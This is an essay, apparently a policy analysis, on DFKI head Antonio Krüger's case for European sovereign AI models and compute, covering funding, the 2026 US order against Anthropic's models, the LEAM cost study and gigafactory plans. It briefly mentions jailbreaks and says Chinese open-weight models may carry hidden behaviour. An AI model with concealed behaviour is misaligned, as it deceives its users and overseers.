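# Antonio Krüger's case for European sovereign language models and compute

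## Who Antonio Krüger is and what he means by sovereignty

Antonio Krüger is a German computer scientist who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI in German). He argues that Germany and Europe should build their own foundation models, which are large AI models that others adapt to many uses, and their own compute, the processors and data centres needed to train and run them. The best-known foundation models are large language models, which work mainly with text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The leading ones come from the United States and China, and Europeans who want the strongest models mostly rent them from American companies. Krüger wants to reduce that dependence. He calls this goal sovereignty, a term that people in this debate use for several different things.

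Krüger earned his doctorate at Saarland University in 1999 and has been a professor of computer science there since 2009. His field is human-machine interaction, so he speaks about language models more as a research manager and policy adviser than as someone who trains them. According to his DFKI profile, *Antonio Krüger*, he sat on the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI and is one of 96 experts involved in the International AI Safety Report, which the British government started in 2023. In 2025, according to DFKI, he also chaired the scientific committee of the German AI competence centres, a network of five university centres and DFKI itself.

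### DFKI, its owners and its money

DFKI was founded in 1988 and operates as a non-profit public-private partnership under the legal form of a limited company. It has about 960 staff and 600 graduate students, according to its *Company Profile*.

American technology firms are among DFKI's owners. In its magazine, the institute listed Google, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia as shareholders, alongside German companies such as BMW and Deutsche Telekom. According to the current list on DFKI's website, all four American firms still have representatives on the 38-member supervisory board, along with the federal research ministry, several state ministries and many German manufacturers. Google became a shareholder in 2015 and regularly commissions research from the institute, DFKI wrote in a press release. Nvidia, the main supplier of the processors (GPUs) used to train most AI models, followed in April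 2020, according to DFKI's notice *Accelerating AI Together* (2020).

Most of the money, though, is public. According to its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), DFKI has no institutional base funding and depends on the projects it wins. Public grants were its largest source of income in 2025, and the 22 grants listed total about €71 million. The federal research ministry paid about €25.5 million of that, six federal states a combined total of almost €18 million, the economics ministry €9.1 million and the European Commission €8.6 million. Donations came to about €350,000, nearly all of it from Intel. The five university centres in the competence network share up to €50 million a year in institutional federal funding, whereas DFKI's share of up to €11 million is project funding.

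So the institute has a direct interest in public AI funding. When Krüger asks governments to spend more on models and compute, he is asking for the kind of money DFKI applies for. The register lists him as one of seven people who represent its interests. At a press briefing in March 2021, transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), he acknowledged that DFKI depended heavily on the federal government's AI funding and had profited from its AI strategy. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check it against the views of people who have less to gain.

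The American shareholders have different interests. Google and Microsoft rent out the cloud services that Krüger wants Europe to rely on less, while Nvidia stands to sell chips to almost any data centre Europe builds. A journalist at the 2021 briefing asked whether AI research had a realistic alternative to taking Big Tech's money. Krüger replied that he would not distinguish much between big and small tech, as long as results moved quickly between research and industry. Given that view and those shareholders, he probably does not mean a break with American firms when he speaks of sovereignty.

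### What it takes to make a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, which start at random values. The training program feeds in a passage, compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, and shifts every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. This process minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over trillions of tokens.

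By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A mid-sized model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousand GPUs, each sustaining 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about eleven weeks. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, need far more computation.

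After this first stage, the model only continues text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people or automatic checks prefer. A company can add a round of training on its own documents for a tiny fraction of the original cost. After that, the model needs compute for as long as anyone uses it.

At the 2021 briefing, Kristian Kersting of TU Darmstadt said that Germany could rebuild GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, but that the engineering needed to run it on large computers had not been published. Krüger agreed that Germany had to catch up on infrastructure. He added that the country tended to leave this to its supercomputing centres, and that buying hardware would not help without people who know AI.

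Europe is best placed on two of these ingredients, data and people. Anyone can collect text from the public web, and European companies also hold a lot of data from machines and factories that never appears there. Europe also trains good researchers, although Krüger said in 2021 that many of the German ones worked in Silicon Valley or Asia.

Europe largely buys its chips and cloud services from abroad. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three American hyperscalers (companies that run cloud data centres at very large scale), hold about 70 per cent of the EU cloud market and European providers 13 per cent, according to a European Parliament study cited in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). In an interview with Diplomatisches Magazin, *The AI companion*, Krüger called Germany "first class in the enterprise software sector, but not in hyperscalers". Across information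 technology as a whole, Europe imported 80 per cent of its infrastructure and technology in 2025, according to *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa* (Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus, 2026).

### What the word covers

In his public statements, Krüger treats sovereignty as something Europe can reach by investing and building. Saarland University (2025) pointed readers to a newspaper interview with him under the headline that a European AI makes us technologically sovereign. At GITEX EUROPE, a technology fair in Berlin, he said that more investment could expand technological sovereignty, as reported in DFKI's *Prof Antonio Krüger at GITEX EUROPE*. In a May 2026 keynote, summarised in DFKI's *Europe’s best chance for AI leadership*, he named talent, infrastructure and industrial data as the drivers of AI sovereignty and called for more infrastructure "across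 all layers of the technology stack". He also thinks time is short. According to a notice from Saarland University (2025) about his appearance on the broadcaster ZDF in November 2025, Europe has a window of one to one and a half years.

These statements give a goal and a means but do not define sovereignty. A testable definition that fits them is the ability of a state, firm or public body to choose, inspect, change and keep running the digital technology it relies on. Others in the German debate stress particular parts of this ability. Kersting wanted Germany to keep up with models like GPT-3 so that it could also change them. Lennart Kuhn of DFKI listed data sovereignty, regulatory compliance, transparency and control over infrastructure when he spoke to Kaufmann (2026) for *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*.

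The definition does not require self-sufficiency. Bernhard Rohleder, head of the German digital industry association Bitkom, told Kaufmann that a sovereign country has substantial capabilities of its own in key technologies and decides freely where to buy the rest. A buyer with three suppliers in three jurisdictions may be safer than one tied to a single domestic firm.

Data protection is also distinct from sovereignty. Krüger describes it as one of the "prerequisites for the concept of personal freedom", which makes it a right that individuals hold against whoever processes their data. An American provider can fully respect that right and still withdraw its service, while a fully European system can spy on its users.

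The same goes for "trustworthy AI", a phrase that often turns up in the same speeches. In the magazine interview, Krüger described Trusted AI as "comprehensible, explainable, and reliable AI that can guarantee its functionality", so that an authority can certify it for critical decisions. A system can meet that description regardless of where it comes from. At GITEX he presented trustworthy AI as a competitive advantage for European companies, which is a claim about markets and needs separate evidence.

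The European Commission treats sovereignty as a matter of degree. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act has four levels of sovereign cloud, as Ströbele Romero describes. A cloud for data that isn't very sensitive has to meet only a few criteria, while the top level, for the data most important to security, excludes non-European providers. In November 2026, member states and the European Parliament were still working out their positions on the act.

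### Four cases

The differences become clearer with concrete set-ups. Each row below is a system that a German company or ministry might use.

| System | Who can switch it off | Who can inspect it | Who can change it | How easy it is to replace | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model rented through a cloud in Frankfurt | Model provider, cloud company, US government | Provider; customers see outputs and published documents | Provider; customers only within its settings | Easy, but the substitute is often American too | EU law for the service, US law for the companies |
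| Foreign open-weight model on a German server | German operator | Operator can examine the parameters, often not the training data | Operator can adapt it, but rarely repeat the original training | Easy while others keep publishing models | German and EU law, plus the maker's licence |
| German-trained model on Nvidia chips in a German data centre | German operator; the US can stop new chips | Developers, down to the training data | Developers, including a full retraining | Model easy, chips hard | German and EU law, plus US export rules for the chips |
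| Wholly European stack | European operators and governments | Depends on how open the supplier is | Depends on the supplier | Hard, with few suppliers | EU and national law |

The recent evidence is strongest for the rented model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Enforcing a nationality rule across a shared cloud service was impractical, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and hosting them on a server in Frankfurt would not have preserved access. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*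 described the order as, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

Access returned about three weeks later, after Anthropic accepted conditions that included close coordination with the US government on future releases, according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026). Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors had kept running. American customers had also lost the two models, but on their own government's orders. Fritzi Köhler-Geib, a member of the Bundesbank's executive board, saw the episode as proof of how strategic these models have become. She argued in the Bundesbank's *Interview with Fritzi Köhler-Geib* that Europe has to develop alternatives if it lacks access to such models.

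Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and once the file is on a German server, its maker cannot take it back. Users still depend on the maker for new versions, which it can stop publishing at any time, and they cannot see the training data. For many users, this may be enough. Patrick Glauner of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, commenting on the German government's October 2026 agreement with Nvidia, welcomed models that companies can adapt and run themselves but warned against mistaking such a partnership for technological sovereignty. His statement is one of five collected in Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026), *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*.

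Training the model in Germany removes the blind spot but not the dependence on American chips. Installed chips keep working whatever Washington decides, but they age within a few years, and the operator can then order new ones only if US export policy allows it. Björn Ommer of LMU Munich, writing in the same collection, accepts this dependence for now. Ommer argues that control over operation, data and use is what counts, even with US chips, and that Europe would lose its chance to build its own AI systems if it shut itself off from those chips today. Ommer calls the Nvidia agreement a bridge and wants Europe to develop other hardware suppliers alongside it.

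A wholly European stack would remove the exposure to foreign law, but nobody has one that can compete. Köhler-Geib and colleagues expect that no state will manage a fully independent chip supply chain, even in the long term. They still propose an EU programme for chip production, which they score 5 out of 5 for its effect on sovereignty and 2 out of 5 for feasibility. In the meantime, they want Europe to identify where the rest of the world depends on it and exchange guarantees with the US, China and Taiwan. One such dependency is on the Dutch company ASML, the largest supplier of the advanced machines that print circuits onto chips. Renting a closed model from a French company rather than an American one also wouldn't make it easier for a German ministry to inspect or change the model.

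In practice, Krüger supports something closer to a German-trained model on American chips, although his "all layers", in his institute's summary, sounds like the wholly European stack. He called the opening of Deutsche Telekom's AI data centre in Munich very good news, according to DFKI's *New AI infrastructure for industrial value creation in Germany*, and the model projects in which DFKI has taken part, OpenGPT-X and Soofi, fit the same description. Most plausibly, he wants European control of models and data centres soon and treats chips as a longer-term task, which puts him near Ommer.

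## The argument for European models, premise by premise

Krüger makes his case in speeches, interviews and short press statements. Put together, they amount to an argument with four premises:

1. AI, and the foundation models under much of it, is becoming a base for the whole economy.
2. Europe gets its foundation models from a few foreign firms.
3. That dependence is costly or dangerous.
4. Europe has the talent, infrastructure and industrial data to build models that are good enough for its needs.

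If all four premises hold, Europe has good reason to build its own models. But a lot depends on what "good enough" means, because a model that spots faulty welds has to meet a very different standard from one meant to replace Claude.

### A base for the whole economy

Krüger made this claim most plainly in November 2025, when the German AI competence centres met in Saarbrücken. According to DFKI's *German and French AI Competence Centres Strengthen European AI Sovereignty* (2025), he said that AI was becoming "a central operating system for the economy and society" and that the challenge was to make it as dependable as an electronic calculator. That May, he had told the broadcaster BR24 that AI could create a lot of value in Europe too, according to a Saarland University notice (2025).

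Both statements concern AI in general, and much of the AI in German factories doesn't use language models. In a Cisco survey cited in Hannover Messe's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026), nearly two-thirds of German industrial companies said they already used AI in production, although only about 100 of the executives surveyed were German. Typical systems predict when a machine will fail or use cameras to find defects. According to the same article, ChatGPT and its rivals have proved less relevant on the factory floor than people had hoped. A country could run systems for predicting failures and finding defects for years without a foundation model of its own.

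Language models may still matter as a way to use other services. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI in Europe*, Katharina Morik of TU Dortmund sees them as an interface to many services, as the World Wide Web was for the internet. Krüger also expects industrial data to feed the next generation of "physical AI", models that control robots and machines.

The premise is plausible for AI as a whole, but the comparison with an operating system goes too far. Companies write their programs for one operating system and then find it hard to leave. A language model takes in text and returns text, so a company can often swap one for another after some testing. How much dependence matters will depend partly on how long switching stays this easy.

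### Who supplies the models

Hardly anyone disputes that the leading models come from the United States and China. It is less clear that Europe has only a few alternatives. France has Mistral, the best-known European developer, which announced about €1.7 billion of investment in September 2025 at a valuation of nearly €12 billion, according to Kaufmann.

Open-weight models widen the choice further. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong one in early 2025, Feiyu Xu, SAP's former head of AI, pointed out in Table.Media's *DeepSeek* (2025) that users could download it and use it without sending queries to China. Xu saw the main competition as between open and closed models, and only secondarily between countries.

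Neither point removes the dependence. Mistral is large only by European standards, and an open-weight model from China is still foreign, and its next version may never be released. But the premise needs narrowing, because Europe depends on a few foreign firms only for its strongest models and has plenty of choice among weaker ones.

### What the dependence costs

Krüger worries about relying on any single supplier. On a Deutsche Telekom podcast, recorded after the company opened its Munich data centre in February 2026, he warned against confusing sovereignty with complete autonomy. The goal, according to DFKI's summary of his remarks, is freedom of choice. He added that companies regard their data as a valuable asset, so it makes sense to offer them alternatives under European law. Hans Uszkoreit, a scientific director at DFKI, put it more bluntly in the Table.Media interview with Xu, saying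 he doubted that American or Chinese politicians would always use core technologies for the benefit of all humanity.

The US order of June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best evidence for this worry. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, without a specific explanation of the security concern behind it. German trade media were still writing about an "AI shutdown" in late October, but manage it's *KI-Abschaltung entlarvt Europas digitale Verwundbarkeit* (28 October) is about the June order, not a second incident.

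Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. In *US Access Ban on Anthropic's Fable/Mythos 5*, Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep called this justification flimsy because every leading model is vulnerable to some jailbreaks. He argued that a government that applies such a standard selectively has a political tool. Within a week, the French and German economy and digital ministers jointly called for AI sovereignty (Davies, 2026, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*).

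Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin, found in a November 2025 study that German federal bodies mostly run non-European open models on their own hardware, which leaves little risk that a supplier could blackmail them. The June order is consistent with that finding, because it cut off a rented service but didn't affect downloaded models.

Küsters answers that he expects the order to push companies and authorities towards open-weight models, increasingly Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek. These may come with opaque training, built-in censorship and hidden behaviour, and running them locally fixes none of these problems. He considers technological self-sufficiency unrealistic and wants Europe to have competitive open-weight models of its own. The FOKUS finding also concerns only the federal administration. A software company that had built its product on Fable 5 was worse off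 in June, although it could have moved to another American model the same evening.

Another remedy is diplomatic. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites the episode as a reason to set up a transatlantic forum where governments could settle such conflicts as more advanced models come out.

The events of June showed that users can suddenly lose access to the strongest rented models. The small industrial models Krüger recommends cannot replace Fable 5, so the episode supports a European frontier model, or a deal with Washington, better than it supports his proposal.

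### What Europe has to build with

In his May 2026 keynote at the Rise of AI conference in Berlin, Krüger argued that Europe could count on its talent, infrastructure and industrial data. According to DFKI's summary, Europe was attracting more AI researchers from abroad, its infrastructure was growing, and its leading industries had been digitising for more than 15 years.

Krüger's main argument is about data. He told the news agency AFP that German industrial data is much better than what the Americans or the Chinese have, according to Gulf News' *AI-powered robots offer new hope to German factories*. Outsiders can't easily check this, since companies keep such data secret. Critics in the same report object that German companies use their data in a piecemeal and isolated way. Two factories with similar presses may record different measurements, at different intervals, under different labels.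 To train one model on both, someone has to make the records compatible, and both owners have to agree.

Krüger knows that the owners are reluctant. He said in DW's *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026) that Germany will stay competitive if it builds infrastructure "trustworthy enough for companies to hand over their data". A technique called federated learning could make this easier, and Morik considers Germany particularly well known for it. Each company trains a copy of the model on its own premises, keeps the raw data there, and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, which combines them.

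Infrastructure is the weakest of the assets Krüger cites. In November 2025 he said that Europe had the computing infrastructure it needed "with the AI Gigafactories", the EU's planned very large AI data centres. A year later the tender for them was still open, according to Ströbele Romero. Hannover Messe reported that by June 2026 Krüger was calling the slow development of infrastructure and business ecosystems Germany's biggest shortcoming.

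DFKI as an institute gave DW a longer list of what Europe needs: growth capital, investment in data centres, energy and chips, a less fragmented single market, and more demand for European products. In the statements by Glauner and colleagues, Patrick Glauner doubts that compute is the main problem and puts capital, entrepreneurship and lighter regulation first.

These gaps would probably rule out a European competitor to the strongest American models in the next year or two. They are less of an obstacle to small models, which need far fewer resources.

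### Why small and industrial models

The first argument for small models is that they need less hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single workstation GPU. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 25 data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes each just to hold its weights.

Adapting a small model is also cheap. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so training an 8-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens of company documents takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. One GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about 33 hours. A mid-sized manufacturer can afford that and keep its documents in-house.

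On competition, Krüger told DW that industrial AI lets Germany "play to its strengths" with smaller, specialised models that draw on more than a decade of data from the Mittelstand, the country's small and medium-sized companies. American developers trained their models largely on the public web, where this data doesn't appear.

Small models also suit what he calls Trusted AI, meaning systems reliable and explainable enough for an authority to certify. An inspector can test a model that classifies welds by using a fixed set of photographs of good and bad ones. Nobody can compile such a set for a general chatbot, because its users could ask it anything. However, a small model is not automatically explainable, since a person cannot read eight billion parameters any more easily than a trillion.

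In the keynote, Krüger named "Twinned AI" as a focus alongside Trusted AI and small language models. DFKI's summary doesn't define the term, but it most likely refers to AI coupled with digital twins, which are data-driven copies of real machines or factories. An AI system could then test a new setting on the copy before anyone applies it to the real machine.

It is unclear whether Krüger once wanted something bigger. In the interview with Diplomatisches Magazin, given while the European Parliament was still debating the AI Act and so no later than early 2024, he already called Germany a leader in industrial AI. The headline of his May 2025 interview with the newspaper Schwäbische mentions "a European AI", which sounds like one large model, but newspapers write their own headlines. A notice from Saarland University (2025) describes the interview's subject more modestly, as Germany's position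 in the AI race and what Europe still lacks. The demand for large models in the LEAM study was the German AI Association's, not Krüger's.

Krüger explicitly favored small models in a February 2026 interview with DW and again in his May keynote. His emphasis has sharpened, but the industrial aim is several years old. He did not promise in these interviews and speeches to match the strongest general models.

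### Whether specialised models can keep up

Kristian Kersting, of TU Darmstadt and DFKI, is optimistic. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's collection, he argues that the future of AI lies more in combining methods intelligently than in sheer scale. His examples include mixture-of-experts, a design in which only a few parts of the model process each token, and test-time compute, which lets a model spend longer on harder questions. Both save resources, but the big American and Chinese developers use them too, so they don't obviously favour Europe.

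A specialised model can certainly compete on tasks that are narrow, repetitive and easy to measure. For example, a system that detects wear in one type of gearbox from its sound needs thousands of hours of recordings of that gearbox and must respond within milliseconds, but it doesn't need any knowledge of history or tax law.

Broader tasks are harder. Ishansh Gupta, who leads BMW's AI work, told DW he would like to ask a model how a strike in Poland might affect a carmaker's supply chain. Gupta thinks answering this requires models that grasp cause and effect, which could be up to five years away. It also requires knowledge of Polish labour disputes, haulage and substitute parts, which a model trained only on machine data would lack.

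General models can also do well in specialist fields. Experts regard Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both general models, as particularly good at finding flaws in software. A company can also let a general model read its internal documents as the model works, or train an open-weight model on them. The advantage of industrial data belongs to whoever holds the data, and the holder can use it with a model from anywhere. Many companies won't send trade secrets to an American cloud, so they need the trustworthy infrastructure Krüger calls for, but a foreign open-weight model on a German server would satisfy many of them.

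According to DFKI's *Soofi Announces Model for Industrial AI in Europe*, the Soofi consortium, which includes DFKI, compares its Soofi S model only with others of similar size. The consortium's technical lead, Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS, says the model is a foundation for industrial AI and "not intended as yet another general-purpose chatbot". That is a sensible aim, but it leaves programmers, researchers and lawyers with the same foreign suppliers.

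Krüger's economic forecast makes this gap more serious. He told DW that industrial production would still play a big role in five to ten years but would "not be the most important sector", and that Germany had to become a service economy, above all in digital services. Services run largely on text and code, where the big general models are strongest. If he is right, a strategy built around factories protects a part of the economy that will become less important.

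### A "CERN for AI" or industrial applications

Holger Hoos, an AI professor at RWTH Aachen University, wants a much larger European effort. He has long called for a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded research centre modelled on the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. It would gather enough researchers and compute in one place to do work that no single university can afford. Hoos and Krüger are not opponents. Hoos co-founded CLAIRE, a European network of AI institutes to which DFKI belongs, and joined a panel on gigafactories at the Saarbrücken meeting in November 2025.

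They differ on how much to concentrate resources. Krüger chaired the scientific committee of a network spread over six centres and wants to use that network to carry out the government's plans. Uszkoreit, his colleague at DFKI, complained to Table.Media that Germany divides its money among some 20 centres and labs. He said each has enough to publish respected papers but none can build "the truly big systems". He would prefer one to three elite centres but expects the federal states that got none to protest. His reasoning is close to Hoos's and applies to any plan that relies on a network of medium-sized institutes.

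The European Commission has meanwhile moved away from the goal of developing frontier models. When it announced the gigafactories in February 2025, it wanted them for frontier models and said the race for AI leadership was far from over. In 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, who also holds a top post at Siemens, advised Europe to focus less on frontier models and more on using AI in industry. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen took up the idea in her State of the Union speech on 16 September, as Ströbele Romero reported. She said Europe needed its own computing capacity, especially for security, but didn't have to develop the frontier technology to gain the most value from it.

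Germany's economics minister, Katherina Reiche, expressed a similar view. "We probably won't win the race when it comes to large language models", she said in *Reiche sees industrial AI as offering competitive advantage* (2026). Björn Ommer gave a technical reason in October, arguing that frontier language models cost far more than models for other kinds of data, and that the expense continues after training because someone has to run and secure them.

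Krüger and the Commission now largely agree on industry, but they differ on the underlying models. Von der Leyen's plan works with any foundation model that European companies can get, including an American one. Krüger, commenting on Soofi S, wants "an independent and future-proof AI infrastructure", which implies that the base model should be European too.

The Commission's course is cheaper, but it depends on continued access to the best models, which was briefly cut off in June. Krüger's course would give factories a fallback if that happened again. Replacing a withdrawn frontier model with a European one would take an effort on the scale Hoos has in mind, and even that might fail.

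### Allies in France and Canada

No European country is likely to manage this alone, and Krüger wants Germany and France to lead. He argued in Saarbrücken that only close cooperation between the two could bring about the necessary change in AI models and infrastructure, according to DFKI's *All Hands Meeting of AI Competence Centers* (2025).

DFKI's French partner is Inria, the national institute for computer science, which has coordinated France's AI strategy since 2018. The two institutes have worked together for decades, at first between Saarbrücken and Nancy, and signed a formal agreement in January 2020. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Working Together for Applied AI* (2026) describes how mixed teams carry out their joint projects.

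On 18 June 2026, six days after the order against Anthropic, they signed an agreement in Paris to set up a French-German Center on Artificial Intelligence. Krüger had been promoting a joint strategy with Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, since at least June 2025, so the centre was hardly a reaction to the order. Krüger said the partners were "moving beyond mere declarations of intent" with the centre.

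Its central part is a "Project Factory", which will turn joint research into prototypes and software. Companies from both countries will get direct access to the projects, initially in fields such as manufacturing, health and mobility. Exchange programmes and summer schools are meant to attract researchers, and a think tank will advise politicians and businesses on regulation, ethics and standards. Other universities, companies and public bodies can join, according to DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026).

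The partners planned to open offices in both countries from July 2026 and to start the first programmes late that year, so it is too early to expect results. They announced no budget and no plan to train a foundation model. The centre fits Krüger's preference for applications and technology transfer, but as described it would do little to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign base models.

Krüger's other intended ally is Canada. In the May keynote he called for closer collaboration with Canada on reliable AI, and DFKI has since announced a partnership with Mila, a research institute in Montréal, at the city's ALL IN conference, according to DFKI's page on Krüger. Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, chairs the International AI Safety Report, to which Krüger contributes. On the Telekom podcast, Krüger described sovereignty as having several suppliers and friends to choose from. A Canadian partner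 fits that aim better than it would fit a plan for Europe to do everything itself.

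## The call for public compute and money

The German campaign for publicly funded AI compute began without Krüger. In 2021 the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), which represents AI companies, launched an initiative called LEAM (Large European AI Models). That October, during the parties' first talks on a new federal government, it invited supporters to a workshop in Berlin. Their main demand was energy-efficient compute that scientists, industry and start-ups could all use.

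The KI Bundesverband's *Deutsches KI-Ökosystem fordert die zukünftige Bundesregierung zu schnellem Handeln auf* (2021) lists among its participants and supporters Philipp Slusallek, who represented DFKI and the research network CLAIRE, and Hans Uszkoreit, who represented the company Giance Technologies rather than DFKI. It does not list Krüger, who seems to have said little or nothing in public about LEAM.

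The economics ministry commissioned a feasibility study from the KI Bundesverband, and DFKI was one of eight partners on it, alongside Fraunhofer IAIS, two law firms and several companies. The association led the project and published the study on 24 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. About 75 per cent of large AI models came from the United States and another 15 per cent from China, according to the association's press release (KI Bundesverband, 2023). The demands that follow are the association's, and DFKI helped work them out.

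### What €380 million would have bought

The KI Bundesverband's *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland* proposed building one supercomputer purely for AI, with a service centre around it. The machine would have resembled Selene, a computer Nvidia built for itself, with 560 servers of eight GPUs each. It could have trained a model the size of GPT-3 in a week to a week and a half. About 60 staff would have run it, helped customers train and adapt models, and advised companies.

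Over four years this would have cost €379.5 million. Of that, €260 million would have gone to hardware, €77 million to electricity, €36 million to staff, and about €6 million to rack space and offices. The Decoder's *German initiative aims to build a European AI infrastructure* put the cost at €350 to 400 million. An earlier concept paper from 2022 estimated about €300 million plus €20 million a year, or about €380 million over four years.

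Two of the sums don't add up. The partners assumed that the machine would run at 65 per cent of its maximum load on average, but their electricity bill of €19.3 million a year is the cost of full load:

4,200 kW × 8,760 hours × 1.5 (for cooling and other overheads) × €0.35 per kWh ≈ €19.3 million

At 65 per cent the bill would be €12.6 million, and the four-year total would fall to about €352 million. The partners also expected to sell a fifth of the computing time at €2.25 per GPU-hour. They estimated the revenue at €14.5 million a year, although their own inputs give €17.7 million.

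Neither slip changes the outcome much. Even with another €5 million from adapting models and consulting, the centre would have earned about €23 million a year against costs of roughly €90 million. Someone would have had to cover the remaining €67 million or so every year it ran.

The partners also priced a cheaper version, in which a cloud company would build the cluster and LEAM would promise to buy 60 per cent of its capacity. This would have cost about €59 million a year, with almost no money up front. But the cloud company could go bankrupt, move the machines abroad or sell itself to a foreign buyer, any of which could undermine the project's goal of sovereignty. The experts interviewed for the study preferred a dedicated machine, but the partners left the decision open.

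### Public, private or mixed

Three sets of rules complicated the question of ownership. One is EU state-aid law, which generally bars governments from giving a company an advantage that distorts competition in the single market. Whether the law applies depends on what an organisation does, not on its legal form. Developing models that anyone may use freely is normally a non-economic activity, so public money for it is not state aid. Renting out GPUs and selling advice are economic activities. A publicly funded centre may carry out both kinds of activity if it keeps separate accounts, never covers commercial losses with public money and limits commercial use to 20 per cent of its capacity. Otherwise it may need the European Commission's approval, which can take a long time.

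Procurement law obliges public bodies to put contracts out to tender, and at the time those above €215,000 had to be tendered across Europe. The third problem is that public-sector salaries for highly qualified people are far below what companies offer. Organisations funded mainly by public grants usually may not pay their staff more than the state pays comparable employees.

A purely private company would avoid most of this, but it would have to make a profit, and the partners thought private investors were unlikely to carry the whole risk. They expected paying customers to crowd out the training of open models, and smaller European languages to suffer because they bring in little money.

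That left a public-private partnership. The state can hire a private operator by contract, but one common form, the concession, works only if the state is obliged to run an AI computer, which was doubtful. The partners preferred a joint company because they wanted LEAM to be permanent. In a German limited company (GmbH), public and private owners can divide the shares as they like, instruct the managers and cap their own liability. Founding one generally requires no tender, unless the state assigns it a public task at the same time.

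A joint company that gets more than half its funding from the state must still normally put its purchases out to tender, and the limits on pay may also apply. The partners, which included DFKI, named DFKI as their example of a successful partnership of this kind. But DFKI has never had to buy and replace a €260 million machine, and the partners saw the high investment as the main difficulty.

Their final scenario therefore had two organisations. A publicly funded institute would train open models, and a separate service company would sell computing time, adaptation and advice at market prices. Only the service company could pay market salaries, but the institute would employ the people training the foundation models, who are the hardest to recruit. To address this, the partners proposed letting institute staff take second jobs at the service company.

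### The government's answer

The government replied in March 2023, when the AfD, an opposition party, asked about LEAM in the Bundestag. In its reply, *Initiative LEAM des Bundesverbandes Künstliche Intelligenz*, it called the sum of €300 million plausible and said it was examining the options, including the use of existing data centres and others under construction. It did not share the association's view that a lack of compute posed an acute threat to digital sovereignty. It pointed to four AI service centres that the research ministry was funding with €55 million until 2025, about a seventh of what LEAM would have cost.

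The LEAM supercomputer appears never to have been built, but the idea of a publicly funded open model continued in Soofi. Langkamp reported in *European sovereignty* that Soofi rents its compute from Deutsche Telekom under a contract worth tens of millions of euros.

### What Krüger has asked for since

Krüger put his name to a much bigger plan on 30 September 2025. He was one of seven researchers, four of them affiliated with DFKI, who called for a national AI infrastructure. As Binnig, Peters and colleagues argued in *Cybernation Deutschland* (2025), Germany needs competitive foundation models of its own, including frontier models, and the computers to train them. They set out a timetable:

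- by mid-2026, a public-private partnership to build and run AI gigafactories
- by the end of 2026, a national AI strategy and an AI council at the level of the chancellery
- by the end of 2027, a German AI agency, the first regional computing centres and a clear cut in energy costs for data centres
- by the end of 2028, the first gigafactory
- by the end of 2030, at least two gigafactories and ten regional centres

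The gigafactories would train large models, while the regional centres would adapt and run them. The researchers estimated that one gigafactory would cost €3 to 5 billion and wanted industry and the EU to share the cost. They argued that Germany would have to spend the money anyway, either on its own infrastructure or on American or Chinese suppliers. This is only partly true, because a company that rents a model pays for what it uses, while a government that builds a data centre has to pay for it even if no one uses it.

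The plan is hard to reconcile with Krüger's later interviews. In February 2026 he recommended smaller, specialised models for industry, but five months earlier he and his colleagues had warned Germany against settling for "niche technologies" such as adapting models to particular fields. They also backed a "CERN for AI", by which they meant a Europe-wide research network with access to large computers. Krüger may have changed his mind, or he may want both frontier models and small ones. The wording also may not be his, since parts of the plan come from a newspaper article by two of the colleagues, Haya Schulmann and Michael Waidner.

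To address the problems the LEAM partners had run into, the proposed agency would have a budget secured for several years and be largely free to decide on procurement and pay. The Tübingen AI Center proposed a similar federal computing centre with special rights in a submission hosted by the federal digital ministry (BMDS). It complained that tenders, annual budget limits and rigid procurement rules frustrate ambitious staff. Freedom from these rules would speed up construction, but it would also remove some of the checks on how a small group of experts spends billions.

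Krüger's other remarks on the subject are short. According to an undated Saarland University notice that doesn't mention compute, he has called for a faster expansion of AI projects in Germany. In May 2026 he called for both infrastructure at every layer and much stronger efforts to turn research into products, according to DFKI's summary. Neither remark includes a sum, so the joint plan of September 2025 is the best guide to the amounts.

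### A window of 12 to 18 months

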